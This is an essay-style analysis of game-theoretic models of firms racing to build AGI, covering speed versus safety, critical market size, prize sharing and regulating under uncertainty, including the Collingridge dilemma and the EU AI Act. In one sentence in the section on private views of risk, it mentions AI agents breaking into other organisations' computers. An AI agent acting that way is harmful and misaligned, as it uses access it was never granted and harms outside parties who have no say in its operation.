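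Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. If more firms share the same pool of resources, the industry puts more of it into speed, and the risk of doom once AGI arrives goes up.

The model also has a critical market size, below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI and above which they race even though achieving it has negative expected value. According to Dziuda, a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (Harris School of Public Policy, University of Chicago, 2026).

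An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner, doom costs every firm 300, and the risk of doom is 30% if one particular firm stays out of the race. That firm then expects to lose 90. If it joins, the risk rises to 32%, but it has a one-in-five chance of winning the prize if doom doesn't happen. Its expected loss falls to 82.4, so it joins, although every firm would be better off if nobody raced.

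Firms in this position have a selfish reason to ask for rules that bind all of them. Bueno de Mesquita suggests this could explain why some AI leaders call for regulation while investing billions in development. A firm's call for regulation is therefore poor evidence that it would slow down on its own.

It is less clear which rules would help. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public project can each improve welfare in some environments. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical market size. When there are few firms, extra computing power may let them spend more on safety as well as on speed, so limiting it could raise the risk.

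The race model's compliance zone depends on developers bearing the losses they cause, so it gives little reason to expect compliance when everyone shares the catastrophe. Tan, whose model has no such deterrent, cites Growiec and Prettner (2025), in which a higher existential risk makes people more impatient, so they invest less in reducing it.

Imitation has a further problem with existential risk. In the race model, developers copy whoever earns more on average over many races, including those that ended in ruin. But nobody would be left to learn from an existential catastrophe, so developers would only ever see unsafe rivals that had avoided catastrophe. In the short race, those rivals earn more than safe ones whatever the true risk. On this reading, the compliance zone disappears. I think this is a strong reason not to apply the zones to human extinction, even if they are useful for ordinary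 product disasters.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a March 2026 review whose authors include Han and Lenaerts, defends the private view of risk by arguing that many of the worst dangers of advanced AI, unlike those of nuclear weapons, may fall first on its developers and immediate users. That could be true of a failed product launch, but it is harder to believe of an AI agent that breaks into other organisations' computers, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026.

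### What one careful firm can achieve

The models differ in how they predict rivals will respond if one firm slows down first. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, a firm that can convincingly commit to spending more on safety should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, and one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. In the short evolutionary race, a lone safe developer loses the prize and other developers don't copy it.

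These differences come from the models' assumptions. In Gan's model, labs adjust their research to one another, and a lab that arrives later has a lower chance of the prize but can still win it. In the evolutionary model, developers follow fixed strategies during a race, and the slower one always loses. A voluntary pledge therefore looks more useful if rivals can check it and if a lab can still win after a small delay.

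Gan's model suggests that a rule's effect could depend heavily on what it covers. In the model, three labs race through the last stage of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule limiting the share of computing power that goes to research would extend this stage to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. Requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, while leaving it free to race, would cut the chance only to about 54%.

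These are results for a scenario, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan fitted the strength of the contest so that labs would race at the speed he assumed. But the contrast matters for the evolutionary model, where "safe" means both careful and slower. Gan applies this contrast to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits, but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In his model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from going faster.

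### A prize that firms can share

The policy advice for short races also assumes that one firm takes the whole prize. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* argues that this need not happen, because open models already exist alongside commercial ones and companies can specialise in different fields, prices and customers. The review adds that firms can cooperate on safety, for example by testing each other's systems or building shared benchmarks.

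The simplified short-race payoffs show how much this matters. Suppose the slower firm gets a share r of the prize when the race ends, and keeps it even if the winner has a disaster. The collective threshold stays at 1 − 1/s, because two equally fast firms still split the prize. By the usual test for risk dominance, imitation favours safety when

$$(1-p_r)\,s < \frac{1/2 + rs}{3/2 - r}.$$

At s = 1.5, giving the slower firm 20% of the prize lowers the selection threshold from 0.78 to 0.59. Giving it 40% lowers the threshold to 0.33, which equals the collective threshold, so the dilemma zone disappears. The slower firm would get 40% if the two firms divided the prize in proportion to their speeds, as they already divide the market in each round.

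A government that can't observe precautions might therefore do better to change how firms share the prize, for example through competition law or compulsory licensing. Even then, with outside harm of h = 10, the public would want safety at any disaster risk above 0.04, but imitation would lead firms to adopt it only above 0.33.

Gan also finds that the contest for the prize explains much of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and a common rule. The labs ignore the harm they do to each other as well, so the contest's share of the gap depends on which problem is removed first. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap, and the contest's average share over both orders is 65%. If the chance is 25%, the figures are 69% and 44%.

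In the same model, labs that publish every finding immediately slow to the coordinated pace, because none can get ahead. Gan warns that real open-source releases come with a delay, leave some research private and also reach foreign rivals. Sharing profits would avoid those difficulties, although firms would have to agree on the shares before they knew who had won.

### Deciding without knowing the risk

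A regulator will rarely know which zone a race is in. Suppose the disaster risk in the short race with s = 1.5 is either 0.2 or 0.6, and each developer's payoff counts as 1 when all developers are safe. Imitation makes developers unsafe in both cases.

| | $p_r$ = 0.2 | $p_r$ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator enforces safety | 1 | 1 |
| Regulator does nothing | 1.2 | 0.6 |

If the risk is 0.2, forcing developers to be safe loses 0.2. If it is 0.6, not forcing them loses 0.4. Enforcement is therefore better on average when the probability that the risk is 0.6 is above one third, even if the race is probably outside the dilemma zone. At a probability of one third, the average risk is 0.33, which is the collective threshold. As long as imitation would lead developers to choose unsafe development in every plausible case, the regulator can compare the average risk with that threshold and ignore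 the rest of the distribution.

When one of the possible risks is very high, the same beliefs about risk can support opposite policies, depending on how developers behave now. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.9. In the long-run theory, developers become safe at 0.9 even without a rule, so a rule adds nothing there, and its harm at 0.2 leaves an average loss of 0.1. But if most developers are already unsafe, imitation can keep them unsafe for a very long time. Doing nothing then loses 0.85 at the higher risk, and the rule gains about 0.33 on average.

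The drawbacks of enforcement raise the probability needed to justify regulation. Inspectors must be paid, careful firms must prove that they are careful, and some of them will fail inspections by mistake. Incomplete enforcement is especially dangerous in a short race, because a firm that evades the rule takes the prize from all the firms that obey it. Harm to outsiders lowers the probability needed. With h = 10, society does better under safety in both columns of the table, so only the drawbacks of enforcement could justify not regulating.

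The choice also depends on the speed advantage. With the rough value of 1.16 estimated from OpenAI's pauses, all-unsafe development is worth about 0.93 even at a disaster risk of 0.2. Enforcement then helps the developers in either case. The same is true if they count total payoffs instead of payoffs per round.

### The case against uniform rules

The main concern in the paper about a rule for every race is lost innovation, and the model supports that concern when skipping precautions saves a lot of time. Forcing safety on developers who face no disaster risk lowers each one's payoff by s − 1, counting the all-safe payoff as 1. The loss is 0.5 at s = 1.5 and 2 at s = 3. Failing to enforce safety in the dilemma zone never lowers their payoff by more than 2/3. So if unsafe development is more than about 1.67 times as fast, developers can lose more from too much regulation than from too little.

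*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) describes simulations in which developers who punish every unsafe rival lower welfare in the innovation zone. The loss is greatest when punishment sets the punisher back a little and the rival a lot. The paper also warns that heavy regulation can keep small start-ups out and leave the market to a few big companies. Han and colleagues prefer to let firms choose whether to make binding safety agreements, and to sanction only those that break them.

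That worry about entry conflicts with the finding of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that more firms make an AGI race more dangerous. Choi and colleagues find that competition can lead firms to deploy too early, to gain a first-mover advantage, or too late, because they wait to learn from a rival's experiments. A regulator would have to know which problem it faced before deciding whether the market needed more firms.

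A regulator would also have to know the risk and the speed advantage in advance, and early in a technology's life there is little data on either. The paper by Han, Lenaerts and colleagues links this to a problem that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, governments can still change it but don't know what it will do. By the time its effects are clear, it may be too entrenched to change.

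Whether the Collingridge dilemma favours waiting depends on whether rules are easier to lift or to add later. Suppose the same firms will run ten races with the payoffs in the table above, and the regulator learns the true risk after the first. If it can lift a rule then but can't impose one late, needless regulation loses 0.2 once, while a missing rule loses 0.4 ten times. Enforcing the rule from the start is then better if the chance of the higher risk is above about 5%. If rules are permanent but easy to add later, enforcing from the start is better only if that chance is above 83%.

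Pearls and Irritations' *The AI arms race is putting safety last* (2026), a column prompted by the attack on Hugging Face, assumes something like the first situation. It argues that governments can correct rules that prove too strict, but may not be able to undo the results of rushing. That seems right for catastrophes, but it is less obvious for milder risks, because once a rule makes every firm safe, nobody sees how unsafe development would have turned out. To discover that the rule was too strict, the regulator would need other evidence, such as laboratory tests or results from countries without the rule.

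### Timescale and the EU's AI Act

Han and his co-authors think a regulator that can't measure the risk can still ask how long the race will last. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021) state on a conference poster that the best regulatory action for society depends on timescale as well as the level of risk. *To Regulate or Not* therefore proposes that the European Union's risk-based approach to AI also consider timescale.

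The EU's 2024 AI Act does not do so. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. It bans some uses of AI and sets strict duties for others, such as screening job applicants. Extra duties apply to general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and one sign of such a risk is the amount of computing power used to train them.

None of these tests measures how close a developer is to dominating its market, or how large the prize is compared with its current income. Two firms selling recruitment software have the same duties whether one of them will dominate the market next year or in 20 years. The Act's duties begin on different dates depending on the type of system, not on the length of any race. The Act comes closest to the race model in its criteria for systemic risk, which include how many business users an AI model has in the EU. That number gives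 some indication of market income, b, but not of W or B.

I don't think this is a serious gap. The Act exists to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so it covers risks to the outsiders that the race model omits. A job applicant needs the same protection from a biased system in a long race as in a short one. Timescale could be more useful for deciding which firms to inspect first, since firms close to a large prize have the strongest reason to skip their duties.

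Even for that purpose, inspectors would need to know the ratio of the prize to market income, and much of the information would have to come from the firms. Even a firm that tells investors it will soon dominate its market has a strong incentive to tell inspectors that the race has barely begun.
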